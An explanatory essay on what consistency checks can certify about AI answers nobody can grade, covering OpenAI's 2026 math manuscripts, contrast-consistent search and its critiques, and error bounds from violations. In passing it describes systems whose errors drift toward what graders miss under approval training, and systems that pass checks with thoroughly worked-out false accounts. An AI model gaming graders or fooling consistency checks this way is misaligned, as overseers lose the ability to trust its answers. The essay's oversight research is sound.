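# What consistency checks can certify about the answers of superhuman AI systems

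## Judging answers that nobody can grade

A consistency check tests whether an AI system's answers to related questions fit together. If a system puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50%, a person can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing anything about the weather. Because the check needs no answer key, it appeals to people who work on oversight (judging and correcting what AI systems say or do), especially when a system knows more than its overseers. But a system can pass the check and still be wrong, because false answers can also fit together.

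### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on open problems in fields from geometry to theoretical computer science. Most of the work came from an AI model that the company had not released. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, reported that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also shared versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The other proofs exist only as prose, and somebody has to read them. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, according to International Business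 Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with catching the mistake, but in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found it.

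Reading the rest is slow work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his specialty. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A commentator in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to assess the results. Its output described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The two AI systems' answers conflict, and the reader has no obvious way to tell which is right.

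The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) took a more optimistic view in *New Math from OpenAI*, arguing that the model's own checking must be fairly good because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had. This is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many of the manuscripts anyone had read closely, and that number was small in the days after the release. Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Both may well be right about the batch as a whole, but a mathematician who wants to build on one particular manuscript learns little from either estimate.

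### Why grading breaks down

Most oversight of AI systems works by grading. A person, or a program with an answer key, compares an answer with what the grader takes to be correct and gives it a score. Developers use the scores to report how accurate a system is and to train it, adjusting the system so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. Both uses depend on how closely the scores follow the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it.

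If a grader approves correct answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *b*, then by Bayes' rule their approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*b*. Approval from a competent grader, who approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, multiplies the odds by 19, which raises a 50% chance of being correct to 95%. Approval from a grader who cannot follow the argument, and who approves 60% of correct and wrong answers alike, multiplies the odds by 1 and so carries no information.

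The ratio can even fall below 1 when the truth looks wrong to an informed person. Frontier mathematics may include such cases. According to Infobae, several mathematicians said that some of the questions in the October release went against what experts had believed. A grader who relies on the accepted view would mark down a correct answer to such a question and pass a wrong one.

*b* depends on the system's training as well as on the grader. When developers reward approval, a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a correct one. Over many rounds, the system's remaining mistakes tend to be the ones this grader does not notice. The approval rate goes up, but nobody can tell from that alone whether accuracy went up too.

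Better graders help for a while, but expert attention grows far more slowly than the supply of answers that need it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". It admitted in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by September the pace of a newer model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians. In late October, it announced a 1,147-page proof related to the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is holding the proof back and would first "like to be convinced that it is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

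Ground truth can be unavailable for other reasons too. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studies three tasks where those reasons differ: chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Anyone can see who won a chess game, but no human can say whether a particular move by a superhuman program was the best one. A forecast about 2035 can't be checked until 2035, which is too late for anyone who must act on it now. A bail decision may never be checkable, because if the court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended on release. Fluri and colleagues observe that human judgment is a poor substitute for ground truth in all three settings.

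In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can settle whether a formal proof follows from its axioms. No comparable tool can settle whether a central bank should cut interest rates, or whether an AI system gave its actual reasons for a recommendation. For such questions, overseers need evidence that does not depend on knowing the answer.

### Rules that the true answers must obey

The proposal of Fluri and colleagues is to test relations between answers. Call the system *f*. Give it inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, whose correct answers y₁, y₂, …, yₙ exist but are unknown. A consistency rule is a pair of relations, P on the inputs and Q on the answers, such that

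P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

In words, whenever the questions stand in relation P, their true answers must stand in relation Q. People have to be able to verify both relations, and this is usually much easier than answering the questions. The system is consistent with respect to the rule if its own answers satisfy Q whenever the questions satisfy P:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A violation is a case where P holds but the system's answers break Q. Any violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. If every answer were correct, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all i, then Q would hold for the system's answers because it holds for the true ones. This argument doesn't require knowing any yᵢ, and for the same reason it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

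In their football example, x₁ is the question of how likely Argentina is to win the 2026 World Cup, and x₂ is the question of how likely Argentina is to survive the group stage, the opening round that eliminates the weaker teams. The relation P between the two questions is that no team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage. The relation Q is that the answer to x₁ must not exceed the answer to x₂. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, then the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both. Someone can establish this without knowing how good any of the teams are.

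For a question about probability, it is more useful to define the "true answer" as the probability that a given body of evidence supports than as the perfect forecast in hindsight, which is always 0% or 100%. The rule still applies under this definition, because no evidence can support a higher probability that Argentina wins than that it survives the group stage. If a system answers 50% for winning and 40% for surviving the group stage, no single body of evidence could justify both forecasts.

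Answers of 50% and 90% pass this check, but so do 5% and 10%, or 1% and 99%. A program that picks both numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 100% passes half the time. The random program would soon fail if we added more rules. For example, the chances of winning across all 48 teams must add up to 100%, and the chances of surviving the group stage must add up to 3,200%, since 32 teams advance. But a forecaster who knows this format and nothing about football could give every team, from the strongest to the weakest, a 1-in-48 chance of winning and a 2-in-3 chance of surviving the group stage. These forecasts would satisfy every rule mentioned so far.

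### Agreement, belief and truth

People who hear that a system's answers are consistent may also assume that the system is honest or that its answers are correct. Consistency, honesty and correctness are separate properties, and much of the trouble with using consistency as evidence comes from confusing them.

Anyone with a set of answers and a consistency rule can test whether the answers agree, but whether they are true depends on the world. A third question is whether an answer reports what the system believes. Here, a system's belief about a claim means the verdict, if any, that it carries internally and that shapes its behaviour across different tasks. Whether a given system has anything so definite is an empirical question.

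The withdrawn manuscripts show that papers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two of the three papers depended on the faulty one. Papers that share a construction will agree about it even if it is unsound, so comparing the three on that point would have revealed no conflict. The episode doesn't show whether the model believed the mistaken claim. If it did, it was faithfully reporting a false belief, as an honest person does when mistaken.

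A consistency check also cannot establish whether a system believes its answers. A system that has learned to predict what a typical football fan would say about Argentina will give consistent answers if the fan's opinions are consistent, even where its internal estimate is quite different. Another system might hold two conflicting estimates, as people often do, and fail the check because it reports both honestly. A system can also give a true answer that it does not believe, for example because its training rewarded the textbook answer and the textbook happens to be right.

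Only one implication among these three properties holds by logic alone: if all the answers are true, they agree. A violation therefore proves an error, but a pass does not prove that the answers are true, because false answers can also agree. Inferring belief or truth from agreement requires a further premise. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, explicitly assuming that a system can give consistent answers more easily when it is telling the truth. That assumption is plausible for a person improvising an alibi, but less obviously safe for a system that can work out a false story in full detail before it answers.

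Another way to get at belief is to look inside the system. A language model processes text by computing very large collections of numbers, and the numbers it computes internally for a particular input are its activations. A feature is a property of the input that an observer can read from those activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. To read a feature, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. In a simple form the probe multiplies the activations **h** by a list of learned weights **w**, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability:

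p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training a probe to detect French is straightforward because people can supply thousands of correctly labeled sentences, but they can label statements as true or false only where they already know the answers. A probe trained on those labels might detect truth, or it might detect what educated people accept as true, and the two are the same on the training examples. Probing for truth therefore runs into the same problem as grading the answers directly. One response is contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels and looks for truth in the activations by consistency alone.

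### What a certificate has to state

It helps to be strict about the form of a conclusion, because so much depends on which property the evidence supports. Here, a certificate means a claim about a system together with its scope, its level of confidence and the assumptions it rests on. If one of these is missing, readers will tend to assume a generous version of it.

Even a Lean proof needs this treatment. The confidence it gives is about as high as possible, but its scope is the formal statement in the code. That confidence extends to a paper written in English only if the paper and the code contain the same argument. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code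 does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does reflect a genuine solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof is sound, but readers were wrong to treat it as verification of the proof in the paper.

In the Argentina example, if the system answers 50% and 40%, the check certifies that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. This certificate covers a single pair of answers, has the certainty of a logical deduction, and assumes only that the rule is valid and that both forecasts draw on the same evidence. If the system answers 50% and 90%, the check certifies only that this pair does not break this rule. People running an AI system in a hospital or a ministry would want such a certificate only as evidence that the forecasts are accurate, or at least that the system is not misleading them.

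Some certificates may follow from consistency alone, while others need further assumptions that connect consistency to truth. One possible assumption is that different sources make their errors independently, so they would be unlikely to agree if they were wrong. Another is that few features inside a model behave the way truth does, so a search by consistency would find little else. A third is that accuracy on questions people can check carries over to questions they cannot. A fourth is that violations are rare if a determined adversary fails to produce one. Each assumption is empirical and can be false of a system that passes every consistency check.

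## What contrast-consistent search found instead of truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to answer yes-no questions without labels. They worried that training on human text or human ratings can lead a model to output falsehoods, even if it computes internally whether a statement is true. They proposed to find that computation by searching for a feature that obeys the rules of logic, arguing that few features besides truth would.

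### From contrast pairs to a probe

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from contrast pairs, each of which is one question written twice with opposite answers attached. For the question "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on each text separately and records the activations at the end of the text. One text is true and the other false, but nobody has to label which is which.

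The texts also differ in their last word, and a probe that detected only "Yes" or "No" would look perfectly consistent. Burns and colleagues try to remove this difference by normalization. They average the activations over all the "Yes" texts to get **μ**⁺, average them over all the "No" texts to get **μ**⁻, and subtract:

**z**(x⁺) = **h**(x⁺) − **μ**⁺ and **z**(x⁻) = **h**(x⁻) − **μ**⁻.

Subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts removes whatever the word "Yes" contributes equally to all of them. This step works best when about half of the correct answers are "Yes". If all of them were, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the average would remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the original experiments all used balanced datasets.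 They found that imbalance can impair the method and question whether it is truly unsupervised.

The probe is linear, as in the previous section: p(x) = σ(**w** · **z**(x) + b). Labels would normally tell the training procedure which weights are good. CCS replaces them with two losses, which are penalties that training tries to make small. The consistency loss penalizes a probe when its probabilities for the two texts do not add up to one:

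L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]².

A probe could satisfy this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, which would tell nobody anything. The confidence loss rules that out:

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The confidence loss is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It would not work alone, since a probe could minimize it by giving every text a probability of zero. Training minimizes the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all the pairs, which favors probes that put one text of each pair near 1 and the other near 0. Burns and colleagues trained ten times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss.

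To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

Values above 0.5 go in one group and the rest in another. The losses don't determine which group is true, because a probe that gets every question backwards can also be consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better score, so their evaluation used one bit of information from the labels.

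They also describe a way to avoid this in principle. Suppose the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups. Then one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false. The group the probe assigns it to is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions and the probe already sorts statements by truth.

### The original result

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. They reported that CCS beat zero-shot accuracy, which is measured by asking the model directly without worked examples, by 4% on average. For this comparison, they also adjusted the model's threshold so that it gave each of the two answers half of the time.

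CCS averaged 71.2%, and this baseline averaged 67.2%. Both averages exclude T0, one of the six models, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The difference ranged from a gain of almost 13 percentage points on T5 to a loss of about 2 on RoBERTa. An ordinary probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

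The researchers also tested whether CCS could recover an answer that the model did not give. They began the prompt with absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was evidently detecting something other than the model's final output.

This is weaker evidence about lying than it may seem. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, noted that the prefix significantly hurt only one of the six models, so CCS's robustness on the other five is largely untested. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the false answers did. They did not test models that actively deceive. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting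 Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, later came closer to such a test by training models to make systematic errors on cue.

### Any set of answers can score perfectly

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) asked whether the CCS loss favors truth. They proved that for any labeling of questions with 0 and 1, however arbitrary, some probe reproduces those labels and achieves the best possible loss (Theorem 1).

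An example with three questions shows why. The questions are labeled 1, 0 and 1, without regard to the correct answers. For each question, p(x⁺) equals the label and p(x⁻) equals one minus the label.

| Question | Correct answer | Arbitrary label | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
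| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |

The averaged predictions p̃ are 1, 0 and 1, which exactly match the arbitrary labels. Two of the three answers are wrong, and the total loss is zero.

The general proof is the same calculation with a letter in place of the numbers. Let g be the label of a question, either 0 or 1. The consistency loss is [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = [g − g]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{g, 1 − g}², which is also 0 because either g or 1 − g is zero. The proof doesn't use the correct answer to the question, so both losses are zero whether or not g matches it.

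Each question can take either label, so three questions allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 perfect classifiers, and N questions allow 2ᴺ. For a thousand questions that is more than 10³⁰⁰ classifiers, only one of which gets every answer right. The number is so large because the loss examines each contrast pair separately. It contains no rule that connects the answer about cats to the answer about Paris. (Strictly, the function σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss.)

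Real probes rarely get that close, and Theorem 2 covers the imperfect ones. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no labels, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers are those labels. The new probe keeps the original's outputs on questions where the original already gives the desired answer, and replaces both probabilities with one minus their values on the rest.

Suppose a probe outputs p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, so that it answers "Yes". Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to "No". The outputs sum to 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so the consistency loss, which is the squared difference between the sum and 1, is 0.01 in both. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards only probabilities near 0, not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry, so they used a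 corrected version that treats 0 and 1 alike to prove Theorem 2 and run all their experiments.

The theorems show only that wrong probes exist, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that training may never find them. A linear probe may be unable to express most of the 2ᴺ classifiers, and which one training reaches depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization procedure. But linearity rules out few wrong classifiers when there are few questions, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any labeling of the training texts if the activations have more dimensions than there are texts.

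CCS probes often carried over to new tasks, which would be hard to explain if they had learned an arbitrary labeling. Probes that Burns and colleagues trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. Something in the activations was leading training to a useful feature. That feature might have been truth itself, or it might have been whichever feature was most salient, meaning most prominent in the activations.

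### Bananas and sheds

To separate these possibilities, Farquhar and colleagues added other features to the text and checked which features the probes detected. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and T5, both in its original form and in a version trained further to follow instructions. For each setting, they trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points.

They also ran two standard methods on the differences between the activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most and splits the data at the midpoint. K-means here sorts the data into two groups of nearby points.

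In the first experiment, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, all three methods did well on Chinchilla. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, using the same word for both texts of a pair. Accuracy on this question fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews largely by the added word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

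In a plot of Chinchilla's activations, the reviews were still grouped by sentiment, but less prominently than by the added word. The added words had less effect on a task about the topic of a text, where PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla. The instruction-trained model was also less affected, although some of its CCS probes still detected the added word.

On the same topic task, every unsupervised method performed at about chance level with plain T5. A probe trained on labels could solve the task, so the information was present in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it was not salient enough for a method without labels to find.

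### How a linear probe could detect the added word

The banana result puzzled some readers because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word. A probe that detected "Banana" would give both texts a high probability, which would make the consistency loss large. Sam Marks, who was skeptical, asked how training could have produced such a probe.

Co-author Rohin Shah answered that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the label. Let *a* be +1 if the text is labelled "positive" and −1 if it is labelled "negative", and let *c* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". In a Banana pair, the product *ac* is +1 for x⁺ and −1 for x⁻. In a Shed pair, the signs are reversed. A probe that detects *ac* can therefore give the two texts of every pair opposite verdicts with full confidence. Its averaged answer is "Yes" for every Banana question and "No" for every Shed question.

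Normalization removes *a*, because *a* has the same value in all the x⁺ texts. It doesn't remove *ac*, which is +1 in half of those texts and −1 in the other half, and so averages to zero. More thorough normalization would not obviously help. When CCS works as intended on film reviews, the probe also detects a product, the review's sentiment times the label, so a procedure that removed every such product would remove the correct answer too.

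A linear probe cannot compute the product of *a* and *c* from those two features alone, because no weighted sum of them separates the cases where they match from the cases where they differ. This distinction is called exclusive or (XOR). The probe can read it only if the model represents the XOR along a separate direction. Shah claimed that language models do this, even for pairs of features that seem to have no use in combination.

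Marks thought this so unlikely that he ran experiments to disprove it, but he reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right. His texts were true and false statements about the locations of cities, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe on the model LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of the name and whether the statement contained a negation. It could still do so after he averaged out the negation, much as CCS averages out the label.

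A commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, so the strength of the effect may vary between models. Marks did not test Chinchilla or train CCS probes, so his results make Shah's explanation credible but don't establish that it accounts for the banana probes.

### Alice's opinion

Real datasets may contain subtler patterns than the word "Banana" at the end of a question, and they often contain people's opinions. In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character named Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each film review, the prompt included Alice's randomly assigned opinion on whether the review was positive or negative.

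The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's stated opinion accurately but did poorly on the review itself. Mentioning her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and plain T5, but the effect became clear in the instruction-trained model only after her opinion was repeated several times.

The probes may have found Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the label at the end of the text, which requires no representation of anyone's beliefs. Under either explanation, the probe had the required consistency but did not track the correct answer.

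In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about, after three worked examples. In the modified prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. According to the prompt, she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues then tested the probes on texts that Alice had not yet judged, half of them about companies.

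On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for the company texts, while performing relatively well on other topics. The rest gave the correct topic, and the two groups differed only in their random starting weights. Burns and colleagues' procedure would have kept the run with the lowest loss, but by Theorem 2 the loss is not inherently lower for probes that give the correct topic.

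PCA and k-means remained accurate on the company texts, and the instruction-trained model was accurate with both prompts. The evidence that CCS picks up an implied opinion therefore comes mainly from one model. The researchers also tried to find cases where CCS recovered the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but they mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. This failure lowered their confidence that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, though most of them still thought it 90 to 95% likely and one put it at 75%.

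### When the prompt changes the answer

The fourth experiment added no distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, with three prompts that a researcher might choose. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The second introduced a Professor Smith, with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions without the professor.

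On Chinchilla, the default prompt produced the least accurate classifiers, especially with PCA and k-means. The two prompts with instructions did better, so the improvement did not depend on mentioning the professor. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and plain T5 mostly performed at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues regard the extra instructions as irrelevant to what the model knows, and conclude that a method for detecting knowledge should not be sensitive to them. This is debatable, because Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS needs the model to be actively evaluating whether its input is true. An instruction to avoid myths might prompt that evaluation. If so, CCS failed with the default prompt because the model was doing little evaluation for it to detect.

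Either interpretation leaves a practical problem. The researchers could tell which prompt was best because they had the correct answers to TruthfulQA. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can grade would have several plausible prompts, each with its own set of answers, and no obvious way to choose among them.

### How much the consistency loss contributed

If the consistency loss determined CCS's answers, a method without that loss, such as PCA, should answer differently. In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two methods that are each 80% accurate and make errors independently would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of yes-no questions. In every combination they tried, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent.

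There were already hints of this in the 2022 results. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, PCA on the differences within contrast pairs averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) argued that the contrast pairs accounted for nearly all of CCS's performance. Using slightly lower figures for PCA, he calculated that it reached 97% of CCS's accuracy. He suspected that the remaining gap might come from the adjustable constant *b*, which the PCA classifier lacks.

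Farquhar and colleagues say that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely, which overstates the contrast. Emmons presents a calculation, which he credits to Nora Belrose, that shows why. Let *u* and *v* be the scores of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction. After normalization both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

E[(u − v)²] = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv].

The terms E[u²] and E[v²] are large when the scores are extreme, which resembles confidence. The term −2E[uv] is large when the two texts get scores of opposite sign, which resembles consistency. PCA picks the direction where the whole expression is largest, so it favors roughly consistent directions even without a separate consistency loss. The agreement between the methods shows that the CCS loss adds little once a researcher has built the contrast pairs, but consistency may still have played a part.

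Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined the probes themselves, using the models UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He included only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% on some of the easy ones. This is possible because the evaluation counts either a probe's answers or their opposites, whichever are more accurate, so a probe that is wrong 75% of the time scores 75%. A defender of the method, apparently Burns, replied that improving from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

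Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, requiring each to use a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. He found at least 20 such probes, and their accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first was 92% accurate and the second 91%. The reply was that all 20 might classify the statements in nearly the same way, in which case they would be different ways of detecting a single truth-like feature. Roger had not shown that their answers differed on the questions that matter.

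His measurements of the loss are harder to reconcile with the original account of CCS, in which satisfying the consistency rule is supposed to make a probe accurate. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text, and so distinguishes nothing, has a loss of 0.2. On questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often violated the rule by rating both texts of a pair as true, or both as false, yet their averaged answers were mostly correct.

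Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann found CCS sometimes learning features uncorrelated with truth in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that consistency properties alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth.

Roger also reported a result in favor of CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so the method was finding something that different tasks have in common. This could be truth, the model's belief or just what people accept, and the datasets could not be used to tell which. A probe trained on labels has the same ambiguity.

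### What the critics concluded

The Google researchers had hoped to use CCS to detect deception. After their experiments, five of the six authors compared their views and put the probability that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies at more than 95%. They put the probability that other unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful either at about 70%. The lower figure makes sense, since the theorems concern only the CCS loss and a future method could use rules that exclude more wrong answers. These are the judgments of a few people who had worked closely with the method, and nobody has measured how accurate such judgments are.

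One objection to their tests is that Chinchilla had learned only to continue human text. A commenter argued that such a model simulates many human viewpoints and has no hidden knowledge of its own to find. If so, the failures on Chinchilla may be weaker evidence about models trained to act as assistants, and the greater resistance of the instruction-trained T5 is consistent with that. But then accurate CCS answers from Chinchilla would not have been evidence of what the model itself believed either.

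A low CCS loss certifies at most that, on the questions tested, a probe gives confident probabilities that nearly add up to one within each pair. By Theorem 2, a probe with any other set of answers could have exactly the same loss. The loss did not single out truth, so any success CCS had came from what was prominent in the activations.

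## What a failed check proves and what a passed check leaves open

Contrast-consistent search applied a consistency rule to a model's activations. When overseers apply such rules directly to a system's answers, they can use the violations to work out the minimum number of wrong answers, but passed checks don't limit how many answers could be wrong.

### Counting errors

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the negation of each, and all 2,000 questions are different. In 40 of the pairs, the system contradicts itself, for example by answering "yes" to both "Is this proof valid?" and "Is this proof invalid?" One answer in each of these pairs must be wrong, so at least 40 of the 2,000 answers (2%) are wrong.

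The true number could be far higher. A pair that breaks the rule contains exactly one error, but a pair that satisfies it contains either none or two. If *v* is the share of pairs that break the rule and *b* is the share in which both answers are wrong, then

error rate = v/2 + b.

The check measures *v*, which shows only that *b* is at most 1 − *v*. If *v* is 4%, the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

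Now suppose that none of the 1,000 pairs breaks the rule. If the pairs are a random sample of some kind of question, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate on that kind of question is below about 0.3%. With a true violation rate of *r*, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *r* exceeds about 0.3%. The error rate may still be anything from 0 to 100%, because a system that calls every true statement false and every false statement true never breaks the negation rule.

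When the answers are probabilities, the size of a violation also matters. If a system gives an event a 50% chance and its negation a 70% chance, the total is 20 percentage points too high, so at least one forecast is off by 10 points or more. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, extend this reasoning to any set of related forecasts. They treat each probability *pᵢ* as the price of a bet that pays 1 if event *i* happens, and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever the outcome:

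profit = max over bets *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise, and *bᵢ* is the stake on event *i*, negative for a bet against it. The guaranteed profit equals the distance from the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, measured as the largest change to any single forecast. Since the correct probabilities are consistent, at least one forecast must be wrong by at least that much.

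In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the neighboring range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The first two forecasts should add up to the third, but they total only 78.33%. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent moves each of them by about 1.1 points, so at least one is off by at least that much.

All of this assumes that the rule is valid, which is not always obvious. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to screen its test questions and gave the model examples of faulty ones. The claim that at least half of the world's population will live in Asia in 2050 doesn't guarantee that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents, because the world could have fewer than 6 billion people. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give the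 second claim a lower probability than the first.

A violation can also come from the measurement. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, had to discard a first run because the letter for one answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the recorded answers. If a system searches the web separately for each question, its forecasts may also rest on different evidence.

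### What more rules can exclude

A system that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly would pass a negation check but fail a stronger check that also covers "and". Suppose claim A is true and claim B is false, so "A and B" is false. The system answers "no" to A but "yes" to "A and B", which is a contradiction. Another system could give wrong answers only to the two basic claims and derive its other answers from those. It would answer "no" to A, "yes" to B, "no" to "A and B" and "yes" to "A or B". These answers are logically consistent, though the first two are wrong.

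There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer those four questions. Twelve are contradictory, which leaves one for each combination of answers to A and B, and only one of those four is true. Claims are logically independent if no combination of answers to them is contradictory. In general, the answers to *n* independent claims determine the answers to every compound claim built from them, so there are exactly 2ⁿ consistent sets of answers (1,048,576 for twenty claims), and only one is true.

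Adding *m* compound questions increases the number of possible sets of answers to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, but the number of consistent sets stays at 2ⁿ. A system that guesses at random therefore passes with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten compound questions. A pass on many connected questions is good evidence that the system isn't guessing, but a false account that a person or system has worked out thoroughly would pass just as well.

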